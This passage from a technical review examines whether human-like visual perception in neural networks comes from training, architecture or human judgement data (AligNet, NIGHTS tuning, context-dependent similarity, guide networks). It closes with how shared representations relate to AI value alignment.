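The follow-up suggests why training leaves the proportions wrong. To label photographs correctly, a network must separate tabby cats from other classes, but the objective doesn't require it to place tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. Similarly, in contrastive training, once a group of pictures is far enough from all the others, moving it somewhere else hardly affects the objective. Networks do learn some sensible arrangement of broad categories, but as a by-product of training.

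Odd-one-out choices about random objects supply this missing information, but they contain little about finer distinctions. In CLIP, the plain linear map preserved the nearest neighbour of only 12.2% of ImageNet pictures. It also lowered the network's average accuracy at learning new categories from five examples each, from 67.7% to 47.6%.

To prevent this, Muttenthaler and colleagues added two terms to the fit:

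(1 − α) *L*<sub>global</sub> + α *L*<sub>local</sub> + λ‖*W* − *cI*‖²

The first term is the error on human choices, as before. The second grows when the map changes which ImageNet pictures are close together, and the third grows when *W* departs from a uniform rescaling of all the features. The new map preserved 76.3% of nearest neighbours and raised accuracy on new categories to 69.9%. Its odd-one-out score was 60.05%, almost the same as the plain map's 60.13%.

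The two maps treat similar pictures very differently but score almost the same on the odd-one-out test. A map can therefore score high on this test and still lose distinctions that people readily make. For networks trained only on ImageNet, the improved map did not consistently help with new categories, possibly because these networks lack some of the concepts that people use to organise objects.

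### Ten million judgements from a teacher network

A linear map can only rearrange what the last layer contains. Changing the whole network takes far more judgements than people can easily provide. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) describes AligNet, a method that uses another network to generate the judgements.

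They began with SigLIP, a network trained on captioned images, and fitted a linear map to people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS. The fit used estimated probabilities for all three options, not just the option a person chose, so that the map would also reflect how far people disagree. This raised SigLIP's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%, and the adjusted network became the teacher.

Next, the teacher sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters of similar pictures. The researchers drew ten million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and used the teacher's similarities to give each possible pair a probability of being the closest. They then tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. If *p* is the teacher's probability for a pair and *q* the student's, tuning reduces

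mean over triplets of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*) + λ‖θ* − θ‖²

The first term is zero when the student and the teacher agree exactly. The second penalises changes from the student's original weights θ*, to preserve what it had already learned.

To test the students, the researchers collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of detail. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

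| Triplets | Before tuning | After tuning | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Things within one category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Two things from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions, as the explanation about objectives predicts. Within categories, the network that scored best before tuning, an early DINO, stayed at 62.9%. Tuning also made the networks' uncertainty more human-like. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

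Before tuning, one vision transformer represented lizards as close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Tuning moved lizards closer to other animals. The tuned networks also did better on tasks unrelated to similarity judgements. With a single labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, every tuned network improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points.

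Muttenthaler and colleagues argue that hierarchical representations can arise in a system with neither a hierarchical structure nor explicit training on a hierarchy. Their students convincingly lacked a hierarchical structure, since they were ordinary vision transformers, but drawing two pictures from one cluster and one from another arguably taught them part of a hierarchy. The teacher, SigLIP, had also learned from captions, so students trained without captions may have benefited from that as well as from human choices. Since all the students were transformers, the experiment can't show whether another architecture would have learned more or less from the same judgements.

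### Which judgements help with which tasks

The human judgements in THINGS concern broad categories, and those used for calibration concern visible damage to images. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) used the NIGHTS judgements, which concern properties between these two levels, such as pose, layout and number.

For each triplet, the researchers calculated how much further the picture that people rejected was from the reference picture than the one they chose. Calling this margin *m*, tuning reduces

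max(0, 0.05 − *m*)

so a triplet stops contributing once the chosen picture is closer by at least 0.05. They trained small additions to the networks' weights in this way and then compared tuned and original networks on many tasks.

| Task | Comparisons in which the tuned network did better |
|---|---|
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | 18 of 18 |
| Counting objects | 35 of 36 |
| Labelling every pixel | 16 of 20 |
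| Estimating depth | 27 of 36 |
| Classifying natural images | 7 of 42 |

Some of the gains were large. The tuned CLIP found the right garment on its first attempt 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6% before tuning. Counting also improved in a ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, so the benefit isn't limited to transformers.

Sundaram and colleagues also tuned networks on equal numbers of triplets from other datasets, to test whether any extra training would have had the same effect. Training on judgements of distortions or on triplets made from ImageNet labels made little difference to counting and finding garments, and training on THINGS choices made results worse. The researchers suggest that these tasks require information about pose, layout and number, and that distortions are too low-level and THINGS categories too high-level. The same reasoning could explain the losses in classification, since pictures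 that look alike may belong to different categories.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes the pictures along with the judgements. Many NIGHTS triplets differ in the number of objects, so tuning on them could improve counting even if the answers came from a formula. Tuning on the same pictures with a network's answers instead of human ones would separate the effect of the judgements from that of the pictures. Performance on the garment task also declined after about 1,000 steps of tuning, though it stayed above that of the original network.

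THINGS choices did harm in this case but improved classification in AligNet, perhaps because AligNet added a penalty that protected the student's original weights. The plain linear map had already shown that training without such protection can do harm. The tasks also differed, and broad categories help more with classification than with counting. *Beginning with You* (2025) avoids damaging a finished network by training CLIP's image encoder on NIGHTS before the main training on captions, and reports better representations as a result.

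### Similarity that depends on context

All these methods give each picture a fixed representation, so the similarity between any two pictures never changes. Human judgements of similarity can change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The cart is like the canoe because both are vehicles, and like the dog because both pictures contain an animal. When people had a picture of a deer as context, they treated the canoe as the odd one out.

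Born and colleagues let a fourth picture, the context *c*, change how much each feature matters:

*S*<sub>*ij*|*c*</sub> = *x̃*<sub>*i*</sub>ᵀ *A*<sub>*c*</sub> *x̃*<sub>*j*</sub>

The lists *x̃* are the pictures' representations after a fixed linear map, scaled to length one. A small added network computes the table of weights *A*<sub>*c*</sub> from the context picture. In the fruit example, the lemon had a similarity of 0.94 to the tennis ball and 0.76 to the banana. If a picture of a dinner plate made edibility count nine times as much, the lemon's similarity to the banana would rise to 2.27, while its similarity to the tennis ball would stay the same because the ball has no edibility. The tennis ball would then be the odd one out. With a picture of a football as context, it might be the banana again, whereas a fixed set of weights would give the same answer in both contexts.

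The judgements came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most like it. Born and colleagues made each triplet from the two chosen pictures and one unchosen picture, with the central picture as context. They trained on about a million triplets and measured odd-one-out accuracy on others.

| Network | As it was | With a fixed map | With context |
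|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, tuned with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, tuned with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformer, labels | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| Vision transformer, labels, tuned with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added seven to ten percentage points over a fixed map, a relative gain of 11–17%. However, the way the triplets were made may exaggerate its importance. The correct answer is always the picture that the person did not choose as similar to the central one. A model that sees the central picture could therefore do well just by finding the picture least like it, without changing the weight of any feature. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may introduce such regularities. A fair control would use a fixed distance to compare each picture with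 the context.

Even so, the deer example shows a limit in the design of some networks. A network that processes each picture separately and compares the results in a fixed way can't change its answer with the context, whatever judgements it learns from. To behave like people here, it needs an extra component as well as training, much as an aftereffect needs some trace of earlier activity.

### Cost, disagreement and new tests

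Human judgements take a lot of work to collect. The larger version of the THINGS collection took 4.7 million responses from 12,340 people, and it covers only 1,854 objects with one picture each. A teacher network can produce unlimited judgements, but it extrapolates from those same objects, so a set of ten million triplets may repeat the teacher's mistakes throughout.

Collections also differ in how they treat disagreement between raters. NIGHTS includes only triplets on which all six to ten raters agreed, which removes noise but also any cases where people see things differently. AligNet uses estimated probabilities, but these describe a whole population, not any group within it. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that copying human flaws may not be desirable. As a warning, Sundaram and colleagues cite language models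 that shifted towards the opinions of high-income liberals after training on human feedback.

A tuned network might also have learned to pass one kind of test without becoming more human-like in general. The table of context results gives some evidence against this, since the transformer trained on labels rose from 38.6% to 57.9% after AligNet tuning on judgements from another experiment with a different task. But that experiment still tested similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) instead examined how easily people can make sense of a network's features. Networks that agreed with people on broad similarity had more interpretable features, while agreement on fine similarity showed no such relation. The reported significance levels imply that the study used only about six networks, so it could easily have missed a moderate relation.

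Silhouettes and metamers would be a harder test, because they can reveal whether tuning has changed which parts of an image a network uses. The AligNet students would be good candidates for this test, since all their weights could change during tuning. A linear map added to the end of a network would be unlikely to help with metamers from that network's last layer.

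## What each answer implies for engineering alignment

Whether human-like perception comes from training or architecture affects where engineers trying to build it should put their limited time and computing power. Redesigning the network is wasted effort if better training images would be enough, but better images will not help much if the network's design sets the limit.

### If likeness emerges from training

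If human-like perception emerges from training, an engineer can keep a standard architecture and choose images and an objective that encourage it. The right choice depends on which level of perception matters. For instance, training on a few broad classes helps a network judge the similarity of objects more as people do, while starting with poor images and sharpening them during training helps it perceive shape more as people do.

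As networks become more accurate, their agreement with people about visible distortions first rises and then falls, so the most accurate network may not be the most human-like. Engineers should therefore save copies of the network throughout training and score each one against human judgements. They should then test the best copy on new judgements, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck.

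Changing a finished network may alter how well it agrees with people, so that agreement also needs to be measured again. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 trained networks. Removing weights from EfficientNets to make them smaller seemed to reduce their agreement with people slightly, although they learned new categories about as well as before. Training a network to imitate another one seemed to improve both its agreement with people and its ability to learn new categories.

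The result also depends on the test images and the measure. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) recommends combining natural images with controlled ones that separate features that usually occur together. A fitted score is more relevant if a later program will learn its own read-out, and RSA if the program will use distances as they are, as an image search might.

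### If architecture supplies it

If human-like perception must be built into the architecture, engineers make the main decision before training, and changing it later usually means training again. An unusual design may also run slowly on hardware built for common operations and be unable to use weights from existing networks. The drawbacks vary a great deal. For instance, divisive normalization added few weights to a U-Net, while cortical magnification made a ResNet-50 noticeably less accurate.

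To test a mechanism, an engineer should compare a network that has it with an otherwise identical network that lacks it, and train each several times. Hernández Cámara distinguishes human-likeness in responses, in representations and in computations. Most products need only human-like responses, so a mechanism's resemblance to the brain is not a sufficient reason to include it.

### Passing on an architecture's bias through training

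An architecture's inductive bias can also reach a network that lacks the architecture. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained a target network to classify ImageNet photographs while also making its layers resemble those of a second network, the guide. The guide's weights never changed. Training reduced

*L*<sub>task</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [1 − CKA(*A*<sub>*i*</sub>, *G*<sub>*i*</sub>)]

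The first term is the ordinary classification error. *A*<sub>*i*</sub> and *G*<sub>*i*</sub> are the activations of matched layers in the target and the guide on the same batch of pictures. CKA compares which pictures each layer represents as similar, much as RSA does, and equals 1 when the two patterns of similarity match.

In some runs the guide was an untrained ResNet, so it could pass on only how its architecture processes photographs. The table shows how often the correct label was among the target's top five predictions.

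| Target network | No guide | Untrained guide | Trained guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers | 1.7% | 13.1% | 7.5% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers | 34.1% | 39.5% | 43.0% |
| Deep convolutional, no skip connections | 70.0% | 68.2% | 78.9% |

The first row is the most surprising. The untrained ResNet-18 guide classified only 0.24% of pictures correctly, which is below chance, yet it helped the deep network more than a trained ResNet-18 did. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that random representations are easier to match. An untrained guide did not help the convolutional network, perhaps because that network already had nearly the same architecture as its guide.

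The target also took on something specific to its guide. To show this, the researchers measured whether two networks are right and wrong on the same pictures:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is how often the networks are both right or both wrong, and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is how often that would happen by chance. Two networks that are each right 60% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 52% of pictures by chance, so if this happens on 76%, κ is 0.5. When one fully connected network was guided by a ResNet-18 and another by a vision transformer, the κ between them was about the same as the κ between their guides.

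Removing the guide after only 150 training steps made little difference. The deep fully connected network still avoided its usual problem of memorising the training pictures, so the guide may mainly move the weights to a better starting point.

Training and architecture are hard to separate here, because the target network has no local filters but its training objective includes a network that does. One could attribute the improvement to either. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that engineers may eventually add an architecture's bias to a general-purpose network through its training objective instead of building the bias in. An engineer might then use a slow, biologically detailed network as a guide and deploy a fast, ordinary one.

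That is still speculative. With guidance, the deep fully connected network reached 13% accuracy, against 89% for a trained ResNet-18, so guidance closed only a small part of the gap. Subramaniam and colleagues measured the networks' accuracy and their similarity to one another, but not their agreement with people. Scoring the guided networks against human judgements would be a natural next experiment.

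### If the factors interact

If the likeness comes from an interaction, testing one change at a time can mislead. Suppose that a network scores 40 on some test of human-likeness, 41 with a new mechanism, 50 with new training images and 58 with both. With the old images, the mechanism seems hardly worth having. With the new ones, it adds eight points. The size of the interaction is the difference between these two gains:

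(58 − 50) − (41 − 40) = 7

In the experiment that varied both divisive normalization and the visual environment, normalization gave a modest benefit, and only after training on natural images.

The remedy is to train every combination, but the compute required grows quickly. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and training each combination three times produces 96 networks. Engineers can start with small networks, but they should repeat the most promising combinations at full scale, because differences between architectures can shrink as the number of training images grows.

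### If people supply the judgements

Engineers can add human judgements to almost any network after it has been trained. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that fitting a linear map or adjusting a trained network takes much less computation than training from scratch. Collecting the judgements is harder. A thousand pictures form 499,500 pairs and nearly 500 million questions of the form "Is picture A more like B or C?" Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed, and a teacher network can extend a limited set of judgements, as in the method published in *Nature* in 2025.

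The budget should also cover judgements for testing. A flexible enough transformation can make almost any representation fit the judgements it was trained on, so Muttenthaler and colleagues advise testing on new material. Engineers should test on other kinds of judgement as well as other pictures.

Someone must also decide whose perception to copy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths note that the average of a large group may not represent any of its members.

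### Few-shot learning and robustness

Perceptual alignment has an obvious benefit for some products. For example, a program that compresses photographs should discard only details whose loss people will not notice. In other cases, researchers hope that a human-like network will also learn faster or make fewer mistakes.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths approached this question through information theory. Imagine that Alice wants to tell Bob where a new object belongs among objects they both know. She can only answer questions about whether it is more like one object or another. Bob interprets her answers using his own representation, which disagrees with hers on a fraction ε of such questions. Each answer then carries

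*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers Bob needs is proportional to 1/*C*. If ε is 0.1, he needs about 1.9 times as many answers as he would with perfect agreement. If it is 0.3, he needs about 8.4 times as many. At 0.5, the answers tell him nothing. Beyond that point they become useful again, because someone who is nearly always wrong is a good guide once you know to reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, in which students with high or low agreement learn from fewer examples than those in between.

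To test this, the researchers scored their 491 networks against more than 425,000 similarity judgements from about 1,200 people. They then measured few-shot learning, in which a network learns new categories from a few examples (here 1 to 80). They also tested the networks on photographs that usually fool them (ImageNet-A), on paintings, toys and statues of familiar objects (ImageNet-R), and on sketches. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks at each level of agreement.

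| Test images | Highest agreement | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

Few-shot learning followed the same pattern. But the relation looks stronger in the table than it is, because the table shows only 15 of the networks and doesn't adjust for their accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths used all the networks and adjusted for that accuracy, the correlation between distance from average agreement and accuracy on these three sets was only 0.15 to 0.24. That distance predicted about 20% of the variation in learning from a single example.

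The results also fit the theory less closely than they seem to. The theory puts the bottom of the U at chance agreement, but the test put it at the average agreement of the networks in the sample. If the average network agrees with people more often than chance, the theory predicts no upturn until agreement falls to chance. Differences between families of networks could produce the left side of the U instead. For example, all the BEiT transformers agreed very little with people but were good at few-shot learning.

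Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that human alignment is often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. Some networks did well without it, so the claim that it isn't necessary is well supported. Sufficiency is harder to establish by comparing existing networks, and there is a counterexample. The plain linear map fitted to odd-one-out choices made CLIP agree with people more but learn new categories less well, whereas the map that preserved local structure improved both. How an engineer raises agreement therefore matters, as well as how much.

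The benefits also depend on the subject matter. In the comparison of 491 networks, agreement on photographs of objects predicted few-shot learning less well for greyscale pictures of clothes and least well for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that a network should match the underlying physical laws for problems such as protein folding, because human representations are of little use for them.

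### Features that people can understand

People may also find it easier to understand what a human-like network responds to. The May 2026 study *Capability ≠ Interpretability* tested this with six vision transformers and 377 participants. The researchers first used sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly, with the active regions marked, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture, while others described the feature in words.

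On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a transformer trained on labels scored 86. DINOv3 and CLIP scored about 80, and DINOv2 and SigLIP about 71. When participants described features, they were most confident about DINOv2's, even though it had the lowest clicking score, so confidence is a poor guide to actual understanding. Neither a network's ImageNet accuracy nor its ability to separate objects predicted how understandable its features were.

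Agreement with people on broad categories did predict it. With THINGS judgements, the correlation was 0.84 for the clicking scores and 0.85 for how well the descriptions fitted the pictures. Agreement on fine detail, measured with NIGHTS, did not help (−0.41 and −0.47, neither significant). Relying on the same regions of a picture as people do did not help either. The best predictor was whether features responded to small, well-defined regions instead of large areas, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.99.

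If people need to inspect a network, these results favour judgements about broad categories over judgements about blur or pose, and an objective that encourages local features, as DINOv3's does. But the correlations are uncertain because they come from only six networks, and the effect of broad categories was significant with only one of two sets of judgements. The comparison may also favour the networks trained on labels, because the researchers chose the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet pictures, the task those networks had learned.

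### Shared concepts and shared values

Perceiving as people do is different from wanting what people want. A burglar and a homeowner may see the same house in the same way but want different things. Value alignment is the goal of making AI systems share human values, and some researchers argue that it depends on shared representations.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that people and machines need the same concepts before they can share values. A young child who thinks a tall glass holds more juice than a short, wide one will struggle to agree with an adult on a fair division, even if both want to be fair. One of their AI examples is a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. Such a system would interpret an instruction to protect wolves quite differently from a person, even though both use the same word.

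In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), many of the same researchers give the argument a mathematical form. They consider a machine that infers what people value by watching what they do. Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she doesn't know that the building is open, so she goes to the restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows will conclude that she prefers fast food. To avoid this, the machine should infer her values *R* and her understanding of the situation *T̃* together from her route ζ:

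*P*(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) ∝ *P*(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) *P*(*R*, *T̃*)

Suppose the machine starts with equal probabilities that Alice prefers fast food or the bakery, and equal probabilities that she knows or doesn't know the way through the building. If she prefers fast food, she will certainly go to the restaurant. If she prefers the bakery, she will go to the restaurant only if she doesn't know the way through, which has a probability of one half. After seeing her at the restaurant, the machine should give a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third, that she prefers the bakery. A machine that assumed she knew the way through would give a probability of zero.

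The researchers simulated such cases in simple mazes with shortcuts that some walkers didn't recognise. In the hardest case, the walker could reach the preferred goal in only one maze out of three. The model that inferred only the walker's values was confidently wrong, while the one that also inferred the walker's understanding was right. When 100 people watched the same routes, their judgements were closer to the second model's.

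This is good evidence that a machine needs to take people's concepts into account, but it doesn't show that the machine must adopt them. The successful model represents both the shortcuts and the possibility that the walker doesn't know about them. If it had copied the walker's understanding instead, it would have lost useful information.

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides more direct evidence for sharing representations. Its example is a household robot that learns from praise and blame. After a penalty for stealing sweets, the robot should avoid similar actions without having to try each one. In the simplest version of the model, it estimates the penalty for a new action by multiplying the known penalty by the similarity of the two actions. If it represents stealing money as 0.8 similar to stealing sweets,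 a penalty of −1 for stealing sweets leads it to expect −0.8 for stealing money. If the similarity is only 0.1, it expects −0.1 and may well try stealing money.

In their experiments, artificial agents repeatedly chose among written descriptions of actions and received rewards based on human moral judgements. Agents that represented the similarities between actions more as people do learned faster and chose fewer harmful actions. This result held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. However, the experiments didn't test similarities between images, and a network that judges blur or the shapes of animals as people do wouldn't necessarily represent actions as people do.

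*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) argues that AI alignment should address shared representations before values. It holds that methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's ratings of its behaviour, work when people and the system already represent the situation in compatible ways.

The main objection is that human-like representations do not guarantee the right behaviour and are not always necessary for it. In their review, Muttenthaler and colleagues, including Rane, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, compare this to two sorting programs that put a list in the same order by different steps. Two systems can likewise behave alike with different representations, or start from similar ones and behave differently. This is compatible with the experiments on learning values, because a shared representation may make values easier to learn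 without being the only way to learn them. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) adds that a measure of representations may pick out concepts that have little effect on how a system performs its task.

*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) makes a related distinction between systems that understand human values and systems that act acceptably because they understand their task but not those values. To recognise when a new situation puts human values at risk, a system would need to understand the values themselves, other agents' intentions and the effects of actions. Seeing the situation as people do would help, but it would not supply all of that understanding.

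Even complete understanding would not determine the system's goals. Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment "helpful (although not sufficient)" for value alignment. People share most of their concepts, but, as Rane and colleagues point out, they still disagree about values, sometimes violently.
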